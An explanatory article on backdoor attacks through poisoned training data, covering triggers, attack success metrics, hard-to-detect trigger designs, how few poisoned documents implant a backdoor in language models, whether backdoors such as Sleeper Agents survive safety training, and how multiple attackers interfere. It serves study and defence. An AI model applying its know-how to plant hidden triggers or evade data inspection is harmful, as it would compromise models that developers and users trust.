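# Backdoor attacks on machine learning models: how poisoned training data implants triggers, and what happens when several attackers use one model

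## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters a small part of the data used to train a machine learning model. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern. The usual example is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Suppose it has ten labels, including "ship", "frog" and "bird". Before training, the attacker takes a few hundred pictures of things other than birds, pastes a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels into a corner of each, and relabels them all "bird". The trained classifier still recognises ordinary pictures of ships and frogs, but it outputs "bird" when a picture of a ship has the patch in its corner.

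A backdoor is a response that a model learns from poisoned training data. The pattern that activates it is the trigger, and the wrong answer that the attacker wants is the target label. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) illustrates them with a corner patch as the trigger and "bird" as the target label. A trigger can be almost anything that a model can detect, such as a phrase in a text or a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which *BadNets* paired with the target label "speed limit".

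### How altered examples become a backdoor

A classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Its training set consists of inputs paired with labels. For each pair, a formula called the loss gives a low number when the classifier favours the given label and a high number when it favours another. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. It does not check whether labels are true, so a ship labelled "bird" counts like any other example. Early in training it may count for more because, as Turner and colleagues note, the usual training step gives extra weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong. To lower the loss on several hundred patched ships, frogs and trucks labelled "bird", the classifier needs a feature that these pictures share and that correctly labelled ships, frogs and trucks lack, such as the patch.

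The formal version needs little more. Write $f_\theta$ for the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ for the loss. The trigger function $T$ takes an input $x$ and returns the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ is the target label. The poisoned dataset has a clean part $D_c$, made of ordinary pairs $(x, y)$, and an altered part $D_b$, made of pairs $(T(x), t)$. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write training on the two parts together as

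$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[L(f_\theta(T(x)),\, t)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the part named beneath it. The first term is the loss on the ordinary task, and the second is the loss on the backdoor task. The victim need not know that the second term exists. It arises by itself once the altered pairs are in the pile.

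Written this way, the formula gives both tasks equal weight, whereas ordinary training averages over all examples and so weights each task by its number of examples. In their survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply the backdoor term by a factor, which for the basic attack is the number of altered examples divided by the number of clean ones. If 500 of 50,000 images are altered, the factor is 500/49,500, or 1/99. With so small a weight, the attack depends on the backdoor task being easy to learn.

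The two tasks also hardly conflict, which helps the attacker. They would pull the parameters in opposite directions only if clean images contained the trigger too. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues avoided this by putting the trigger in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image. To explain what the training has to achieve, they imagine one network that classifies the input, a second that looks only for the trigger, and a final layer that outputs the attacker's label if the second network has found it. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the model's structure, so the parameters of the one network must do both jobs.

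In dirty-label poisoning, the altered pictures carry wrong labels, as in the opening example, and anyone who looked through the training set might notice a ship labelled "bird". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only pictures of birds and leaves them labelled "bird", so the labels look correct to a person. This is harder for the attacker, because the classifier can learn to recognise these pictures from the bird without relying on the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore distort the birds slightly, so that the patch becomes the easier cue.

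### Three numbers

An attacker wants the trigger to work, the model to appear normal and the tampering to be small. Researchers measure these with the attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and the poisoning rate, respectively.

The ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. The experimenter takes test images that played no part in training, adds the trigger to each and counts the outputs. Images that already belong to the target class have to stay out of the count. Turner and colleagues build this condition into their definition:

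$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in much of this research, shows why ASR should exclude test images that already belong to the target class. Krizhevsky describes it as having ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images in each class. If the target label is "bird", a good classifier will label the 1,000 bird images correctly with or without a patch, so ASR should be measured on the other 9,000. Including the bird images would give a trigger that did nothing an ASR of about 10%, and would raise a true ASR of 50% to 55%.

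An ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 can also result from chance, because a classifier that guesses blindly among ten labels will output the target label for about one image in ten. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes, blind guessing gives an ASR of a little over 2%. This baseline matters when the trigger covers much of the image, because the trigger may then disrupt recognition without steering the model toward any one label.

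An accurate model without a backdoor usually has an ASR below chance but above zero. If it misclassifies 10% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it will label about 1.1% of the images that are not birds as "bird". Real errors are less even. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a classifier on correct labels and then added a trigger to test images from a single class. The classifier labelled 0.1% of the trucks as deer and 6.1% of the dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be evidence of a backdoor for trucks labelled as deer, but not for dogs labelled as cats, since the classifier makes that error about as often without a backdoor.

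Some papers report measures that are easy to confuse with the ASR. Gu and colleagues give an error rate measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, also use "robustness accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that still receive their correct label. Robustness accuracy and the ASR need not add up to 100%, because some triggered inputs receive a label that is neither correct nor the attacker's target. For example, a ship image with a trigger patch counts toward neither measure if the model labels it a truck and the attacker's target is another class.

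Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. It is compared with the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on unaltered data, since a large drop would reveal the attack. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sets a minimum accuracy, tests the delivered model on held-out images and accepts it if it reaches that minimum. The test cannot reveal the backdoor, however many of these images the user tries, because none of them contain triggers.

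The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that an attacker has altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 1% means 500 images, and the 1,500 altered labels that Dey and Islam study make 3%. Authors differ in what they divide by. An attacker may replace existing examples or add new ones. Gu and colleagues add altered copies, and if the copies equal 10% of the original set, they make up 9.1% of the enlarged one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) separates the rate for the whole training set from the rate within one class. In a clean-label attack, 500 altered bird images are 1% of CIFAR-10's training set but 10% of its 5,000 training images of birds.

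With several attackers, a poisoning rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per attacker or in total. Li, He and colleagues state a total and divide it evenly among the triggers, so ten triggers at a total of 1% get 50 images each. Datta and colleagues state the share of their own contribution that each attacker alters. Their attackers together supply 60% of the data, in equal parts. At the standard setting of 0.2, a lone attacker therefore alters 12% of all the data, while each of five attackers alters 2.4%. The same setting also determines how much of the picture the trigger fills, so raising it changes both the amount of altered data and the size of the trigger.

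### What a backdoor is not

Two older attacks also make models err. One is the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker crafts it at test time against a model that nobody has tampered with, typically by querying the model many times or by calculating which small changes to the pixels will shift its output. Gu and colleagues liken the flaws that adversarial examples exploit to bugs, whereas a backdoor is put in the model by an attacker. The practical difference, as Li, Jiang and colleagues describe it, is that the backdoor attacker does the work before or during training and afterwards only needs to apply a known pattern.

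The boundary between backdoors and adversarial examples is less sharp than this suggests. A patched image of a ship that the model classifies as a bird also meets the formal definition of an adversarial example, because it is a slightly altered input that the model gets wrong (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*). The two differ in where the weakness came from, which becomes important once an outsider starts to search a backdoored model for weaknesses.

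Some poisoning attacks only lower a model's accuracy. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST, the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning, because it can make a model too inaccurate to use. In one early case, attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, and spam filters trained on it began to block legitimate mail. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal this damage, whereas a backdoored model is meant to pass them. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few inputs chosen in advance. It needs no trigger, and it does not give the attacker a pattern that works on any input.

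### Who can implant one

Attackers who only contribute data are in the weakest position to implant a backdoor. Developers often collect training data from the web or pay outsiders to supply it, and a contributor can slip in altered examples without any access to the model. Sometimes changing the labels is enough. Dey and Islam consider a labeller, such as a crowd worker, who changes only image labels, choosing them so that the trained model will respond to a trigger that appears nowhere in the training set. In all these cases the developer still controls the training and can inspect or clean the data first.

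An outside trainer has more power. Many users send a cloud service their data and a description of the model they want, and receive trained parameters in return. The service could alter the data, change the training procedure or set parameters by hand, as long as the result has the requested structure and passes the user's accuracy test. Someone who publishes a finished model for others to download has even more freedom, because the user may never see the training data. Li, Jiang and colleagues order these positions from data supplier to model supplier, with the attacker gaining control and the defender losing it at each step.

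Finally, the attacker can be a participant in shared training. In federated learning, many participants each use their own data to compute updates to a common model, and a server combines the updates. A malicious participant can poison their local data or, as NIST notes, send the server a manipulated update.

### More than one attacker

Several attackers can hold any of these positions at once. A dataset gathered from the web has thousands of contributors, and Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that it is unrealistic to assume at most one of them is hostile. Whether several attackers can benefit from the same model depends on their goals, and there are three cases.

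Several attackers may each implant their own backdoor. For example, one contributor to a photo collection may want pictures with a yellow square classified as "bird", while another wants pictures with a red cross classified as "truck". They are called non-colluding attackers because each poisons the data independently and for a separate purpose. Each has a separate ASR, measured with their own trigger. They will rarely alter the same picture. If two attackers each pick 500 of 50,000 images at random, they can expect to have about five in common, so any interference between them must come mainly from what the model learns.

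Backdoors coexist if several of them work in one model at the same time. Overwriting occurs when training a later backdoor into the model removes an earlier one, and cross-activation occurs when one backdoor's trigger activates another backdoor. Datta and colleagues use "backfiring" to mean that each attacker's ASR falls as more attackers poison the same dataset. Li, He and colleagues stress that one person can plant several triggers, so an experiment with several triggers does not always model several attackers. If every trigger has the target label "bird", one attacker's trigger may succeed because of a backdoor that another attacker implanted.

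Several attackers may instead share one backdoor. For example, five participants in federated learning might agree on a trigger and a target label, then all send updates that train the shared model to link the two. Researchers then have only one ASR to measure, and they study what the attackers gain by dividing the work. Attackers can also start sharing a backdoor after training, if the person who implanted it tells others the trigger.

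Finally, an outsider may use a backdoor that someone else implanted. For example, a customer of an image-recognition service may suspect that its model has a backdoor and look for a pattern that activates it. In early work, a well-made backdoor was supposed to prevent this. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) includes as a metric the success rate with a "wrong key", a trigger other than the attacker's own, and sets the desired value at 0%. Sun and colleagues question the assumption that only the attacker's trigger will work. Their outsider has the trained model and some test images, but not the original trigger or the training data, and tries to construct an alternative trigger, a different pattern that activates the same backdoor. Some patches fool even models without a backdoor, so a high success rate alone would not show that the pattern activates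 the backdoor. Sun and colleagues therefore also test their method on clean classifiers.

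## Experiments with one attacker

In most backdoor experiments, only one attacker poisons the model. The results show how many altered examples that attacker needs, how high the attack success rate (ASR) can go and how long the backdoor lasts. They are the baseline for judging what changes when a second attacker poisons the same model.

### How training implants the trigger

Suppose the partly trained ten-label image classifier reaches a picture of a ship with a patch in the corner and the label "bird". The usual loss for one picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the label in the training set. If it gives "bird" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. For a clean picture of a ship, to which it gives the label "ship" with a probability of 0.95, the loss is only 0.05.

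The loss falls fastest when the model learns to respond to the patch, because this lowers the loss on every altered picture at once and hardly affects the rest. Training could also reduce the loss of 6.9 by making "bird" more likely for ships in general, but this would raise the loss on thousands of clean ships. Adapting to the details of this particular ship would reduce it too, but would not lower the loss on the patched frogs and trucks.

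A small calculation shows why clean pictures do not undo the link. Suppose that one unit in the network outputs a positive number $a$ when the patch is present and zero otherwise, and that a weight $w$ connects this unit to the score for the target label $t$. For the usual loss, the derivative with respect to that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[y = t]\big)\, a$$

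where $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, and $\mathbf{1}[y=t]$ equals 1 if the picture's training label is the target label and 0 if not. Each training step moves $w$ against the derivative. For a patched picture labelled "bird" the bracket is negative, so $w$ grows. For a clean picture $a$ is zero, so the derivative is zero and $w$ stays as it was. Only patched pictures with correct labels would push $w$ down, and the training set contains none.

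Real networks are less tidy, because a unit that detects the patch may also respond weakly to other things. Still, Gu and colleagues found something close to this arrangement in their backdoored networks. In the handwritten-digit network, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the image.

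Turner and colleagues observed the same dependence during training. They distorted 300 pictures of cars to make the cars harder to recognise, then added the trigger and kept the correct labels. With the trigger in place, the loss on these pictures was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When they measured the loss on the same pictures with the trigger removed, it stayed high throughout training. The network was relying on the trigger and had learned little from the cars themselves.

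### A visible patch and a wrong label

The first BadNets experiment used a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit as the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network label every digit as the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the digit to give the attacker's label. This attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

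The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto the signs, each about the size of a Post-it note. Networks trained with the square, bomb and flower triggers classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network, but the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

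Gu and colleagues controlled the training and did not look for the smallest sufficient number of altered images. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 by poisoning the data alone, and found it very effective with about 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set. (With one attacker, the rate per attacker and the total rate are the same.)

Anyone who looks at one of these poisoned images can notice the patch and the wrong label. Finding them among 50,000 other images is harder, but a simple filter helps. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set with 100 poisoned images by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. Later attacks therefore tried to make the altered images look ordinary.

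### Faint patterns and ordinary objects

The blended trigger replaces the patch with a faint pattern over the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the researchers mixed a pattern $k$ into a photograph $x$ of a face:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The target was a network that recognised the faces of 1,283 people from a dataset of around 600,000 images. The attacker knew neither the network nor its training data. The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the trigger pattern is. At a ratio of 0.2, a Hello Kitty cartoon looked like a watermark, but a pattern of random coloured pixels was hard to notice.

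With 115 altered images, the random pattern had an ASR of 53.7% when it was as faint at test time as in training. Raising the ratio to 0.5 at test time increased the ASR to 97.4%. Clean accuracy was 97.8%, the same as without the attack. If nobody inspects the inputs to the finished system, an attacker can therefore poison the training data with a faint pattern and recover much of the lost ASR by using a stronger version at test time.

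The 115 altered images were about 0.02% of the 600,000 total, but they were a much larger share of the images labeled with the target person's name, because the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images. Training also drew an equal number of images per person in each round. The overall poisoning rate therefore understates the attacker's influence over the target label.

An ordinary object can also serve as a trigger. Adding faint purple sunglasses to 57 faces in the training set gave an ASR above 90% when the attacker used fully visible sunglasses at test time. With the same number of images, large black-framed reading glasses gave an ASR of only 7.25%, perhaps because they cover less of the face. With 577 images, every pair of glasses gave an ASR above 90%. The researchers then photographed five people wearing real glasses from several angles. For two of the five, 40 poisoned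 images were enough for an ASR of 100% with sunglasses. For the other three, the ASR stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images, and reading glasses were again less reliable. A backdoor that works on edited pictures may therefore be less reliable when the trigger is a real object.

### Correct labels

Pictures poisoned with a faint trigger still have the wrong label. The simplest way to avoid this is to add the patch only to pictures that already belong to the target class, but Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even when they patched 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in a class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

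They therefore distorted the pictures first, in one of two ways, to make the patch the easier cue. One method used a generative network, a program that produces pictures from lists of numbers. The researchers found the numbers for a bird and for a picture of another class, then generated a picture from a point a small part of the way from the first to the second. The other method used adversarial examples as training data. The attacker calculates small pixel changes that raise the loss of a separate, already trained classifier, and adds the altered picture to the training set with its true label. This method was more effective. With 75 pictures, it gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes, and a person would still agree with the labels.

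The patch was still visible, so Turner and colleagues also made it fainter, changing pixel values by 16 on a scale of 255. They copied it into all four corners because developers often flip and crop training pictures at random, which made a patch in one corner nearly useless. This version needed about 300 pictures (6% of the target class and 0.6% of the training set). As with blended patterns, using a fully visible trigger at test time recovered much of the lost success rate. Wherever the faint patch had an ASR above 20%, the full patch raised it to almost 100%.

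An attacker who keeps the labels correct thus needs several times as many examples, or gets a lower ASR with the same number. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence, similarly considers clean-label attacks weaker than ordinary ones, and describes this as a trade-off for being less conspicuous. Its clean-label attack altered a quarter of the pictures in the target class. Before the defence was applied, the attack reached an ASR of 93% on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

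### Triggers that never appear in the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training pictures altogether. Their attack relies on the difference between pixels and features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture in its later layers. Two pictures can look different to a person and still have similar features. The attacker takes a picture $u$ from the target class and a picture $\tilde{s}$ from another class with the patch already on it, then searches for a new picture $z$ that solves

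$$\min_z \; \lVert h(z) - h(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - u \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

where $h$ gives the features. The condition limits the change to any pixel, in most of the experiments to 16 on a scale of 255, so $z$ still looks like $u$. The attacker adds $z$ to the training set with its correct label and keeps the patched picture. When the victim trains a classifier on these features, it learns to assign the region around $z$ to the target class. Patched pictures fall in the same region.

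The researchers first tested the attack on classifiers that separated two kinds of object. They added 100 altered pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on patched pictures from the other class fell to 43.7%, for an ASR of 56.3%. An ordinary BadNets attack with the same number of pictures had an ASR of 57.6%, so hiding the trigger barely lowered the ASR in this setting.

The attack was weaker on broader tasks. With 20 classes, the ASR was 69.3% when the patch had to work on only one source class, but 30.7% when it had to work on every class except the target. Chance was 5%. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, the ASR was 36% with 400 altered pictures and 63% with 1,000, both for a single source class.

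The attack also depends heavily on how the victim trains the network. In most of these tests, the victim took an existing network and retrained only its last layer, so the features that the attacker had used stayed fixed. When the victim retrained three layers, the ASR in a two-class test fell from about 50% to 35%. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the attack is ineffective on networks trained from scratch, but their own version succeeds there. It selects which pictures to alter and changes them so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the attacker's goal would. It also retrains a stand-in network while preparing the pictures, because the features keep changing as the victim's network learns. These extra steps require much more work from the attacker.

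### Warped images and triggers that change with the input

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled gently at a few points. The same warp serves as the trigger for every picture. With 10% of the training pictures warped and relabelled, the ASR was 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on German traffic signs.

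Nguyen and Tran also tested how well people could spot the triggers. They taught 40 people how each attack worked and then showed them 25 genuine traffic signs mixed with 25 triggered ones. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, compared with 8.7% of the signs with a patch and 1.4% of those with a blended pattern. Random guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%. The low figure for blended patterns shows that how hard a trigger is to notice depends on the strength of the pattern, the picture behind it and whether the inspector knows what to look for.

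However, *WaNet* requires control of the training procedure. When Nguyen and Tran only poisoned the data, the ASR was similarly high, but the network learned small pixel traces of the warping process, which made the backdoor easier to detect. They therefore added pictures with different, random warps and correct labels, which taught the network to respond only to the chosen warp. Ordinary poisoned datasets lack such counterexamples.

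All these triggers apply one fixed pattern or operation to every input, and many defences search for that regularity. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), also by Nguyen and Tran, used triggers that vary from picture to picture, but it too required control of training. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, varied the trigger using poisoned data alone. They trained one network to hide a short string of text in a picture with as little visible change as possible, and a second to read the string back. The string is always the same, but the pixel changes that encode it depend on the picture.

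On 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this attack had an ASR of 99.5% at a poisoning rate of 10%. A visible patch had an ASR of 99.7% and a blended pattern 95.8%. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without an attack. A poisoning rate of 2% was enough for an ASR above 95%. When the researchers added the pixel changes made for one picture to another, the ASR dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on a collection of faces. The network trained on faces had therefore learned something much closer to a general trigger than the attack was designed to produce, perhaps because faces resemble one another.

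With these designs, an attacker can avoid nearly every visible sign of tampering, though no single attack avoids them all. The labels-only attack that Dey and Islam tested in 2026 goes further, since it leaves no altered pictures to find. How much these designs lower the attack success rate (ASR) is difficult to compare across the papers, because a design that reaches 99% with a tenth of the data poisoned might do much worse with 75 poisoned pictures.

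### How many examples an attacker needs

Most of these image experiments varied the number of altered pictures but kept the training set the same size. The number and percentage of altered pictures therefore rose together, so the results could not show which one mattered. The answer makes a large difference for language models, because larger models are trained on larger datasets.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained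 versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

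The table shows the share of the training data that 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, represent at each size. For comparison, the last column gives the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the training data, the poisoning rate in an earlier study of poisoned pretraining.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents at a rate of 0.1% |
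|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would require more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, so training on more data would itself protect models. If they need only a fixed number of documents, more data gives no protection and may even help them, because a larger training set draws on more sources where someone could insert 250 documents. The percentage still helps estimate how likely a random inspection is to find the poison. A random sample of a million tokens from the largest training set would contain fewer than two poisoned tokens on average.

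The constant count may seem to conflict with the training formula, in which a larger clean dataset gives the backdoor term a smaller weight. But a larger dataset also means more training steps. Suppose that a dataset has $N$ examples, of which $k$ are altered, and that each step uses a batch of $B$ examples and a step size $\eta$. One pass through the data takes $N/B$ steps, and altered examples make up an average of $k/N$ of each batch. Their total push on the parameters is then roughly

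$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot \eta \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{\eta k}{B}$$

The size of the dataset cancels out if we ignore how much clean examples weaken the backdoor and how the model changes as it learns. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models may offset any remaining dilution because they learn from fewer examples.

The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect this is because it needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

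Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 altered examples were enough for an ASR above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula that they fitted to these runs is

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of altered examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger raises the number needed for an ASR of 80% by only about a sixth. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well. The step size had a much greater effect: raising it 16-fold reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

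The main experiment supports the term "near-constant" only roughly, because it tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. The minimum number needed could have more than doubled between the smallest and the largest model without showing up in the final results. A large increase is less likely, though, because the backdoors began to work after similar numbers of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500.

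The implanted behaviour was also very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is far from stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than the leading models. The result makes an attack on leading models more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could implant a complicated behaviour in them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

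The rule may not extend to every kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack without a trigger, in which text planted in public discussions makes models prefer one answer over another. The poison was a fixed share of all tokens, and its effect before fine-tuning stayed roughly stable as models grew from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. If the larger models also trained on more text, they processed more poisoned documents without a stronger effect, which fits a rule based on percentage better than one based on count. The reason may be that ordinary text on the same subject counteracts poison that has no trigger, but rarely counteracts a backdoor because it rarely contains the attacker's trigger.

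*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also sets the amount of poison as a share of tokens, using gibberish and switches from English to French. Its scaling curves measure performance on clean text, so they show how much poisoning harms ordinary use, not how many documents it takes to implant a trigger.

### What later training removes

Owners often train a model further, to adapt it to a new task or to make it refuse harmful requests, and this can remove a backdoor by accident. In experiments, backdoors have not always survived this training, although by the simple calculation they should, because the additional data seldom contains the trigger.

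Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when someone downloads a model and adapts it to a new task. They took the backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish task had different classes, so instead of the ASR they measured how much the trigger reduced accuracy. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. A network adapted from a clean original scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones, so part of the backdoor had survived.

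The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger drop, of 25%, but to achieve it the attacker had to multiply the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before releasing the network. An attacker who can only contribute data cannot do this. The change reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%.

Further training on clean text gradually weakens backdoors in language models. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. All the models started with an ASR near 100%, which then fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. A high ASR at the end of poisoning therefore does not show how durable a backdoor is. Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes switched language after phrases that resembled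 the trigger, but these errors soon became rare, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor more. Souly and colleagues tested this on Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by placing all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the ASR to almost zero. They also imitated safety training for the backdoor that switched to German, using examples in which the model answered German questions in English. One hundred such examples reduced the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a larger set brought Pythia's close to zero. None of this required knowing the trigger, but the examples trained directly against the backdoor's behaviour, and an owner who does not know what an attacker wants may not have suitable ones.

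*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) misreports this result. It cites Souly and colleagues for the claim that such backdoors survive both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. But the appendix to Souly and colleagues' paper reports that the backdoors largely disappeared under supervised fine-tuning, and they did not test direct preference optimisation. *Agentic Backdoors* also notes that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining looked only at what chatbots write, and did not test whether a backdoor could survive an agent's full training and make it take a harmful action.

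Two 2024 studies that Souly and colleagues discuss also found that backdoors can survive further training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that produced gibberish persisted through both kinds of fine-tuning, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models and found that they survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. However, they implanted these backdoors deliberately after pretraining, so the result does not show that a backdoor from a few poisoned web pages would last as long.

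The effect of model size is also unsettled. In the propaganda experiments, larger models kept less of the poison after fine-tuning. About 40% of the original effect remained at 65 million parameters, but under 15% remained at 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite. However, the propaganda had no trigger, so fine-tuning could act directly on the behaviour. Safety training, by contrast, may never activate a backdoor if the training data doesn't contain its trigger.

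## Experiments in which attackers weaken each other

Two studies from the University of Oxford tested what happens when several attackers independently poison the same image classifier. In most experiments the attacks weakened each other, often reducing each attacker's attack success rate to chance, and the researchers used this effect to build defences. However, the second study found that attackers could succeed together when they all targeted the same wrong label.

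### Dividing a pool among attackers

Datta and colleagues considered a developer who trains a classifier on pooled images. The developer supplied 40% of the images, and the attackers supplied equal shares of the rest. Each attacker had a different trigger, a pattern of randomly placed and coloured pixels that worked when that attacker acted alone. The attackers normally altered a fifth of their images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

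| Attackers | Poisoning rate per attacker | Mean ASR on MNIST | Mean ASR on CIFAR-10 | 92.5% divided by number of attackers | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 96.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 6% | 45.0% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 22.3% | 18.5% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 8.6% | 12.7% | 9.3% | 79.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 74.5% |

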